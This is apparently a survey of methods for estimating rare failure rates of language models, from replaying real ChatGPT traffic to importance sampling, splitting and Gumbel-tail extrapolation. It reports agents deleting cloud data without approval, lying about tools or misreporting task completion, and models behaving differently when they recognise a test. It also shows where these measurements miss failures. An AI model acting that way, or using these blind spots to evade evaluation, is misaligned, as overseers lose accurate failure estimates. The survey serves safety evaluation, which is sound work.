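Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely in advance, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected mistakes in the figures for both alternatives, which reduced the simulation's advantage. The simulation still estimated rates better than challenging prompts did (six of nine behaviours, p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this as confirmation.

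None of these comparisons can reveal errors in the judge, because GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it wrongly flagged the same kinds of harmless reply in both, the forecast would match the rate measured on real replies, but both would be too high.

**Looking for new failures.** Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is a single success, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000.

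That bound is about 20/m, much weaker than 3/m, because searching for an unknown failure takes more data than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would reliably detect a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the environment differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed since the sample. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The total error is then a product:

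forecast/actual rate = (forecast/replay on own traffic) × (replay on own traffic/actual rate)

The first factor compares the same model in the same replay environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in traffic. The second compares the replay with the real product on the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the replay environment. If the older conversations doubled the rate and the replay environment halved it, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

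The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

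This is fairly good news for providers, who can fix software more easily than they can predict how users will behave. But the figure of 2.5 comes from one release, after which people went on using ChatGPT in much the same way. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do. A new tool could lead users to make kinds of requests that the old conversations don't contain.

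Recent conversations are probably the best guide to failure rates. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during those weeks, so the variation wasn't due only to users.

A provider can measure the environment error before release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5, in which the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It predicted, for example, that the rate of disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%.

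According to the same system card, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the previous release that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the outcome. That check shows whether the forecasts were right, and a provider can lose it just by improving its method. A provider could avoid this by keeping the old version of the simulation running until the outcomes are known.

### Whether models recognise the test

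If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Replayed conversations should have an advantage here, since real users wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 traffic, GPT-5.2 replayed on its own traffic, and six groups of traditional tests:

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
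| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers how the model will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests were mostly recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

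This is strong evidence that the replayed chats contained few clues that GPT-5.2 could recognise. It is weaker evidence about what a model infers without stating it, since the last two measures depend on the model writing its suspicions down.

Agents are harder to simulate convincingly. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. The simulation is most realistic when this second model has access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only connections to outside services.

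Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked wrong 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all four aids, the judge picked wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the later test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the figure was 42%, somewhat better than guessing.

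That later simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal tasks and found about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample this size is large enough to compare models on failures that occur fairly often, but by the 3/m rule, a type of failure that never appeared in it could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

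### What outside auditors can do

Outside auditors don't have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the resulting rates of behaviours with those in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

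An auditor can therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common, but will often be wrong about small differences between models. Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The conversations are a poor match for some current uses. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that about two thirds of their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Errors were much larger for the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misreporting whether a task is complete. They also use the 3/m rule to calculate that a failure needs a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing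 at least once in their sample of 100,000 conversations.

WildChat is useful mainly because anyone can run the same conversations through models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies. But they could check forecasts based on WildChat only against ChatGPT's real traffic, and WildChat's own users were talking to ChatGPT models. The error for another company's product could be larger, and only that company has the data to measure it.

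### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Its chance of appearing at least once is about 9.5%. A failure that happened once in 10 million messages would occur about 250 times a day in ChatGPT, which handles 2.5 billion messages daily.

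A sample of 30 million would have a 95% chance of including such a failure, at thirty times the cost. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling cases where failure is more likely, then correcting for the bias. They note that this would still not be enough if the failure depends on a new ability that the old conversations never use.

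## Estimating probabilities too small for ordinary sampling

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used for their reworded requests, can estimate rates too small for ordinary sampling. Other techniques extrapolate from a less safe model or break one tiny probability into several larger ones. These methods can require far fewer replies than ordinary sampling, but most need access to the model's internals, and each relies on an assumption that is hard to check.

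### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from a second model that fails more often, called the proposal model. Each harmful reply then counts for less than one failure, depending on how much likelier the proposal model was to write it:

estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of h(y) × P(y)/Q(y) over N replies

Here y is a reply from the proposal model, and h(y) is 1 if the judge marks it as harmful and 0 if not. P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the original model and the proposal model would write exactly that reply. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the reply's weight.

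Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the proposal model fails 10% of the time, and the proposal model is 10,000 times more likely than the original to write each of the harmful replies. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 1/10,000. Out of 1,000 replies from the proposal model, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 1 in 100,000, the true rate. The number of harmful replies varies by chance, so the estimate has a relative error (its standard error divided by the true rate) of √(0.9/100), or about 9.5%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 11 million replies to be as precise.

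Equal weights are the best case. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal model's replies that are harmful, and D measures how unevenly the model amplifies different harmful replies. In the example, D is 0. A higher r makes the first part smaller, but pushing the model harder towards harmful replies tends to increase D.

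Weights easily become uneven because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model were 5% more likely than the proposal model to pick each token of a 200-token reply, the weight would be 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

### Errors that give no warning

Suppose half of the original model's failures are dangerous instructions in prose and half are the same instructions written as code. The proposal model writes the prose kind in 9.9% of its replies and the code kind in 0.1%. It still fails 10% of the time, but D is now about 24, and the relative error with 1,000 replies is 50%.

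In 37% of such tests, none of the 1,000 replies contains instructions written as code. The tester then sees about 99 failures with identical weights, calculates a relative error of less than 10%, and may never find out that the estimate is only half the true rate.

If the proposal model never writes the code kind, every test gives half the true rate, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise. The formula is right on average only if the proposal model can write every harmful reply that the original can. Testers can guarantee this by drawing some of the replies from the original model, but this helps little in practice because almost every single test still gives an estimate that is too low. If one reply in ten comes from the original, the chance of seeing the code kind in 1,000 replies is 1 in 2,000. When it does appear, its weight of 10 makes the estimate about 1,000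 times too high.

Importance sampling in general is lopsided in this way. Its estimates can't be negative and on average don't exceed the true rate, so by Markov's inequality the chance of an estimate at least 20 times too high is no more than 5%. There is no similar limit on how often an estimate is far too low.

Checking whether the weights look even doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues use this check, but warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

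Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this error in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used two proposal-based methods to estimate how often a small story-writing model would write something toxic, and both estimates were within 8% of the rate from ordinary sampling. They then widened the definition of toxic and reused the same samples. Under the wider definition, ordinary sampling gave a rate of 29 in 100,000, but both estimates were about 60% too low because the proposals had concentrated on the original kind of toxic story. The test was harsh, since nobody had tuned the proposals for the wider definition. But a provider could easily make the same mistake by revising its definition of harm after collecting the samples.

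### First tests on tiny models

Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of work in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, with a much simpler problem than estimating how often a model gives harmful replies. They fed random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, to models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token next. The models ran at temperature 0, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

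To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type through each model. They then picked 256 tokens with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 model calls, with which ordinary sampling would usually find no examples of a given token.

The first of the two approaches was importance sampling, which shifts the random inputs towards those that make the target token more likely, then reweights the results. One version changed the probability of each input token separately, while the other explored whole inputs by a random walk. The first version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

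Activation extrapolation uses a model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to calculate how often the target token would score highest if those activations followed a simple statistical pattern. The best version tested split each activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples could yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

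Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton scored the methods only after adjusting the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. A provider usually has no true rates to fit such a formula to, so its estimates would probably be less accurate.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. They imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen number, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that number as zero. But treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256. A model that misbehaves only after seeing a secret password would be similarly hard for importance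 sampling.

### Using a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies. Their proposal model is a variant of the model under test that is less safe and less likely to refuse. A very unsafe variant produces plenty of harmful replies, but they may be unlike the original model's. To reduce this mismatch, they blend the two models' token probabilities and let the original model finish each reply, so that only the opening tokens affect the importance weight. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then used those settings for the full set.

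They tested the method on the same requests and models as in their 10,000-sample experiment. Estimates from 1,000 replies per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, with a larger reduction in replies for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

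A 10- to 20-fold saving is useful but far below the 11,000-fold saving in the idealised example. It is smaller because many of the requests had higher failure rates, which leave less to save, and because real weights are uneven.

The comparison also can't show whether the method works for much smaller probabilities. If a request fails once in 10,000 ordinary replies, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures in the 10,000 replies, and a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being excluded. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is accurate. The estimate for the same request to Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, which can't be the true probability because a model sampling at temperature 1.0 gives every possible reply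 some chance. The most likely explanation is that the proposal model wrote no harmful replies.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer but less realistic events. They trained the proposal model towards each event with a separate signal that rewards progress towards it, so they needed no examples of the event to start. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with more than 300 events as rare as 1 in a billion. For events such as the appearance of a particular token, they could work out reference probabilities independently.

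For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value when each used 128 samples. An error that large could still change a decision, but 128 ordinary samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

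This is the best evidence so far that importance sampling can work for probabilities as small as one in a billion. It doesn't show that the method works for harmful advice or an agent's misconduct, where a good training signal is harder to design. If the signal doesn't cover some kinds of failure, the proposal model will probably produce too few of them.

### Extrapolating from one model to another

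In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed Logit Path Extrapolation, which also uses a less safe variant of the model. It blends the two models' logits (their scores for each possible next token) instead of reweighting the variant's replies. A setting called α controls the blend, where α = 0 gives the less safe variant and α = 1 gives the original.

They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. On a logarithmic scale, compliance rates below 50% fell roughly along a straight line as α rose, so they estimate the rate at α = 1 by extending that line.

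Suppose a blended model complies in 32 of 100 replies at α = 0.3, 8 of 100 at α = 0.4 and 2 of 100 at α = 0.5. The rate falls by a factor of 4 at each step. If this continues for five more steps, to α = 1, the original model's rate is 2%/4^5, or about 1 in 51,000. If the true factor beyond α = 0.5 were 3, the original model's rate would be about 1 in 12,000, more than four times as high, and the measurements up to α = 0.5 would not reveal the difference.

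Pernice and Aranguri tried the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with harmful prompts that had drawn no compliant reply in 100. Some of these prompts drew at least one compliant reply in 100,000, and the others drew none. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies.

The score in that test was the chance that a prompt from the first group would get a higher estimate than a prompt from the second, so it measures how well the estimates rank prompts, not how accurate the estimated rates are. If every estimate were ten times too low, the score would be the same. Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even.

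The method is therefore a promising way to find which prompts deserve more testing. Its estimates of the rates need more evidence, since Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an empirical observation and may not hold in other settings. They also suggest applying the method to any test with a pass or fail result, including conversations with several turns.

### Splitting one small probability into larger ones

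Splitting methods need no proposal model. They define a series of increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and multiply the chances of getting from one to the next:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(severe, given the last level)

If each of four steps has a 10% chance, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the tester only has to estimate the 10% probabilities.

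In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built a splitting method called RareTrap. It needs only black-box access, meaning the tester can send prompts and read replies but can't see inside the model. They measured how often a model's output becomes extremely long or repetitive, which wastes computing power.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the event was an output of at least 6,000 tokens. RareTrap worked as follows:

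1. Send 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the outputs have at least 492 tokens.
2. Make small random changes to the prompts behind that tenth. Keep a changed prompt only if its output also has at least 492 tokens, and otherwise keep the old one. This takes 900 new attempts.
3. Find the new longest tenth, which starts at 1,022 tokens, and repeat. The tenth after that starts at 2,243 tokens.
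4. Among the last 1,000 prompts, about 23% give outputs of at least 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.3 in 10,000, from 3,700 attempts. If the prompts at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 17%. Ordinary sampling would need about 140,000 prompts to match that. But the real error is larger, because changed prompts resemble the ones they came from.

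Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases involving open models, and the average estimates agreed. They don't claim that RareTrap is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they could check this way.

The main difficulty is that the probabilities apply to artificial prompts. RareTrap builds its prompts from random numbers and the vocabulary of a small language model, so they need not make sense. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Changing the model that supplies the vocabulary could change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but for 0.93% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.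 The results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

RareTrap also relies on a score that rises gradually, and output length is ideal for this. Many harms are all-or-nothing. For example, an agent either deletes a customer's database or doesn't, and a tester may have no way to tell which harmless runs came closest to deleting it.

**Splitting replies as the model writes them**

Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method applies a similar idea to unfinished replies to one fixed prompt. The original model starts many replies at once, each with an equal share of the total probability. Every few tokens, the method sorts the unfinished replies into groups. It copies replies in small groups, which may include replies heading for a failure, and drops some from large groups. The copies divide their group's probability among them.

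For example, suppose one of 1,000 unfinished replies, each with a share of 1/1,000, looks dangerous. The method might make 100 copies of it, each with a share of 1/100,000, and let the model finish each copy separately. If five of them turn out harmful, they add 5/100,000 to the estimate. Because every token comes from the original model, the estimate is right on average however the method groups the replies.

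The grouping does affect the precision. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, with a prompt for which about 1 in 80,000 stories was toxic. Grouping unfinished stories by their toxicity so far was worse than ordinary sampling, because the first few words rarely reveal how a story will end. Their better versions, which grouped the stories first by the model's internal activations and later by the toxicity score, were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

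Even then, repeated estimates from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation about 1.6 times the true rate. Averaging 40 runs gave a good estimate, but a single run would be a poor guide to the true rate. In the same test, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more than estimates from ordinary sampling would have.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble's average error was between 14% and 26% for three harmful requests, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. Each average comes from only five runs, and the failure rates were between 1 in 400 and 1 in 26, which ordinary sampling can measure without much trouble. Weighted Ensemble's main advantage is that a bad proposal model can't make it miss failures, but its savings are too small for it to measure a rate of one in a billion.

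### How closely proposal models imitate real failures

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether a proposal model fails in the same ways as the original. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, write 50 million short replies to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in all. Simple text rules labelled every reply for seven behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. This gave them hundreds of examples of each behaviour from the original model to compare with a proposal model's examples.

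None of the tested methods produced realistic examples with little compute. Giving the model special instructions and altering its internal activity both took little compute, but the resulting examples differed greatly from genuine ones, and using more compute barely helped. Training the model on genuine examples caught up with the low-compute methods after about a million model runs and kept improving. But this requires first finding those examples by ordinary sampling, which is the work that importance sampling is supposed to avoid.

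One of the 21 tasks was swearing in reply to the question "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?", which the original model does about once in 18,000 replies. In the genuine example that Xun and colleagues print, the swearing occurs in an otherwise ordinary definition. The model with altered internal activity wrote fragments of words with a swear word among them. The instructed model came closer to the original, but a typical genuine example was still about 70 billion times rarer among its swearing replies than among the original's. Training on genuine examples reduced that factor to about 22 after 3.7 million model runs.

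Proposal models with higher fidelity also gave more accurate rate estimates when Xun and colleagues used them for importance sampling. The methods that use little compute still had low fidelity on larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on two behaviours that need a model as judge, one of which was directly encouraging suicide.

These findings don't disprove the savings that Angell and colleagues measured. Weakening refusals may produce realistic harmful replies even if pushing a model towards swearing produces nonsense. Xun and colleagues found that the failures caused by altering a model's internal activity depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity. They also found that blending a proposal model with the original, as Angell and colleagues do, made the proposal model's examples more faithful. But a provider can't assume that a method that worked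 for one harm will work for another.

### Guaranteed bounds

A provider may prefer a weaker statement that holds at a chosen level of confidence. The standard tool for making one from ordinary samples is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a lower and an upper limit for a rate. When a test finds no failures, the lower limit is zero. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), a model produced no harmful replies to a prompt at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0, so only the test at 1.0 gave a lower limit above zero.

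Their own method finds a lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply without random sampling. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of any path is the product of its token probabilities. The method searches the tree for harmful paths, guided by the model's internal activations, and adds up their probabilities. If it finds three different harmful openings with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in 10 million, the chance of a harmful reply is at least 7 in 10 million, whatever the rest of the tree contains. If users send that prompt 10 million times, the provider should expect at least seven harmful replies.

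A poor search makes the lower limit too low to be useful, but never false. This is an advantage over importance sampling, where a tester can't tell whether the estimate is too low. However, the method can prove only that a prompt is risky, not that it is safe. If the search finds nothing, the unexplored branches could still contain any amount of harm. Testers still need ordinary sampling and the 3/m rule to get an upper limit.

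The guarantee also depends on the judge and on the assumption that a reply, once harmful, stays harmful however it continues. That assumption is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but less so for a reply that begins with a false medical claim and then corrects it. The limit also applies to one exact prompt, so it can't replace a rate for all the ways users might ask.

### Testing for 99.999% reliability

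Engineers call a system that works 99.999% of the time "five nines" reliable, which allows one failure in 100,000 uses. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure language models at this level, using school maths problems whose names and numbers could be changed. Each problem template had about 100,000 versions, and the model failed a version if the majority of its several answers was wrong.

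The failures were concentrated on particular inputs. In one template, a person juggles golf balls and some fraction of them are blue. About 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when that fraction was 2/7. A test that left out 2/7 would have made the model look more than five times as reliable as it was.

Kim and colleagues use this pattern to reduce the number of model runs needed. They start with random versions of a problem, find which values go with wrong answers, choose those values more often in the next round, and repeat. Importance weights then correct for the oversampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. In another template, with a different model, it took between about 4 and 16 times fewer. The reduction grew as more answers went into each majority vote, which removes random slips and leaves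 the errors that the model makes consistently.

The method needs no access to the model's internals, and Kim and colleagues used it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as well as two open models. Despite the title, the error rates they measured were roughly between 0.1% and 0.01%, or three to four nines of reliability. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate, and those are the ones most likely to have reached five nines. The method also uses the failures it finds to guide its search, so if the first rounds contain none, it is no better than random testing.

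To use this method for safety, a provider would need templates of risky requests and a realistic frequency for each way of filling them in. Kim and colleagues made every version of a problem equally likely, but real users would send some versions more often than others.

### The methods compared

The rates in this table are the smallest that each group reported, or the smallest it could check where the two differ.

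| Method | Access needed | Rates reached | Validation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Model weights | 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion random inputs | Single tokens from tiny models |
| Importance sampling with a less safe variant (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 ordinary replies per request | Can miss kinds of failure without warning |
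| Importance sampling with a trained proposal model (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and training | 1 in a billion | Independent reference probabilities | Small models and artificial events |
| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores from the model and a less safe variant | About 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 replies per prompt, for sorting only | The straight line may not hold |
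| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and replies | About 1 in 4,000 | Ordinary sampling in four cases | Artificial prompts; needs a gradual score |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations | About 1 in 80,000 | About a million ordinary samples | Small savings and widely varying results |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities and internal activations | No fixed limit | Mathematical proof, if the judge is right | Lower limit only, for one prompt |
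| Learned sampling of problem versions (Kim and colleagues) | Prompts and replies | About 1 in 4,000 | Stored answers to every version | Needs templates and some early failures |

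## Extrapolating from tested queries to many more queries

A precise estimate for the tested queries can still understate the risk, because users will send far more queries, and the worst of those will probably be worse than anything in the test. Anthropic's study of rare behaviours proposed the Gumbel-tail method to forecast how much worse. The method extends a straight line through the highest elicitation probabilities in a test to much larger numbers of queries.

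Anthropic compares this extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths, finding a pattern, and predicting how cold the water is further down. Many deep lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which can make such a prediction wrong, and the extrapolation could fail in a similar way.

### The method step by step

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
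2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the survival probability S, which is the share of all queries in the distribution that would score higher. The i-th highest score gets S = i/(m + 1), so the top score in a test of 1,000 queries gets 1/1,001.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
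5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

Anthropic's paper doesn't give the formula in step 3. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) infers it from one of Anthropic's graphs.

The conversion in step 2 keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%. A line through the raw probabilities would soon pass 100%, but ψ has no upper or lower limit, so every point on a line through the ψ values converts back to a valid probability. For example, ψ is about −2.2 for p = 1 in 10,000, 0.4 for p = 50% and 2.3 for p = 90%.

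To get the forecast, let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. The survival probability at that score is 1/n by definition, so the fitted line gives:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, solving for Q(n) gives:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q(n))). The first equation in Anthropic's paper is correct, but the solution has log n − b where it should have log n + b, so anyone implementing the method from the paper has to correct the sign.

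These formulas also imply that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, which is the power law that Anthropic describes.

### A worked example

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the top 1 in 100 queries have a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 1 in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

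| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ p | p that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5% |

A real fit would use the ten highest scores out of 1,000 instead of two points, but they would cover the same range, from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000.

The line in this example has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 98% instead of 0.6%. The misprinted formula would also give 97% for 100 queries, where the test measured 0.01%, so checking the formula against the test data reveals the error.

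The 5% in the last row is the forecast of worst-query risk for a million queries. Strictly, it means one query in a million has a p of 5% or more, so a random million queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one such query.

To forecast behaviour frequency, the tester runs the calculation backwards to find the n at which the forecast reaches the chosen threshold. In the example, p reaches 5% at about 1 query in 800,000 and 50% at about 1 in 100 billion. The same formula gives both figures, even though the second lies eight orders of magnitude beyond the test.

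**Simulating aggregate risk.** The chance of at least one harmful output depends on all n queries, so Anthropic's researchers simulate them:

1. For each of the n queries, draw a random number u between 0 and 1. This is the query's rank, so u = 0.99 means that its p is higher than that of 99% of queries.
2. If u is below 1 − 1/m, take the p at that rank in the test results. Otherwise, take the p from the fitted line.
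3. Multiply all the values of 1 − p together and subtract the product from 1.

In a simulation of 100,000 queries based on the example, about 100 would get their p from the line. Their average p would be about 0.3%, so there is a 26% chance that at least one of them produces a harmful output. The other 99,900 queries would add to this risk. The worst-query forecast for the same 100,000 queries is only 2%.

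### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with records, such as the highest flood in a century. Suppose someone draws many batches of random numbers and writes down the largest number in each. The field's central theorem is that if the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the batches get bigger, that shape must be one of only three types.

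The Gumbel distribution arises when high values become rarer roughly exponentially, so that each extra point of score makes queries rarer by about the same factor. If one query in 100 scores above 5 and one in 1,000 scores above 6, about one in 10,000 will score above 7. On a logarithmic scale, the fraction of queries above each score therefore falls in a roughly straight line. Of the other two shapes, one arises when extreme values are more common than this, and the other when scores have a hard upper limit.

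A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has the survival function S(x) = 1 − e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)). For large x, S(x) is very nearly e^(−(x − μ)/β), so log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β. This is the fitted line, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern, but Anthropic expects them to, by analogy with training. A language model's average error in predicting text, also measured as −log p, tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation used to train it. Searching through n queries for the one most likely to draw out a harmful reply is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the best query might fall as a power of n. This analogy doesn't prove that the pattern holds, but it is a good reason to try the method.

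The forecast works only if the logarithm of the scores' survival function stays nearly straight from the size of the test to the size of the deployment. This isn't guaranteed even when the maximum scores tend towards a Gumbel distribution. The maxima of normally distributed scores do so, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the logarithm of a normal distribution's survival function keeps curving. The test also has to include the kinds of query that will turn out to be the worst.

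### Forecasts of dangerous answers

Anthropic's researchers tested the method on ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out instructions. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key term in the answer, because a real attacker might not know it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each.

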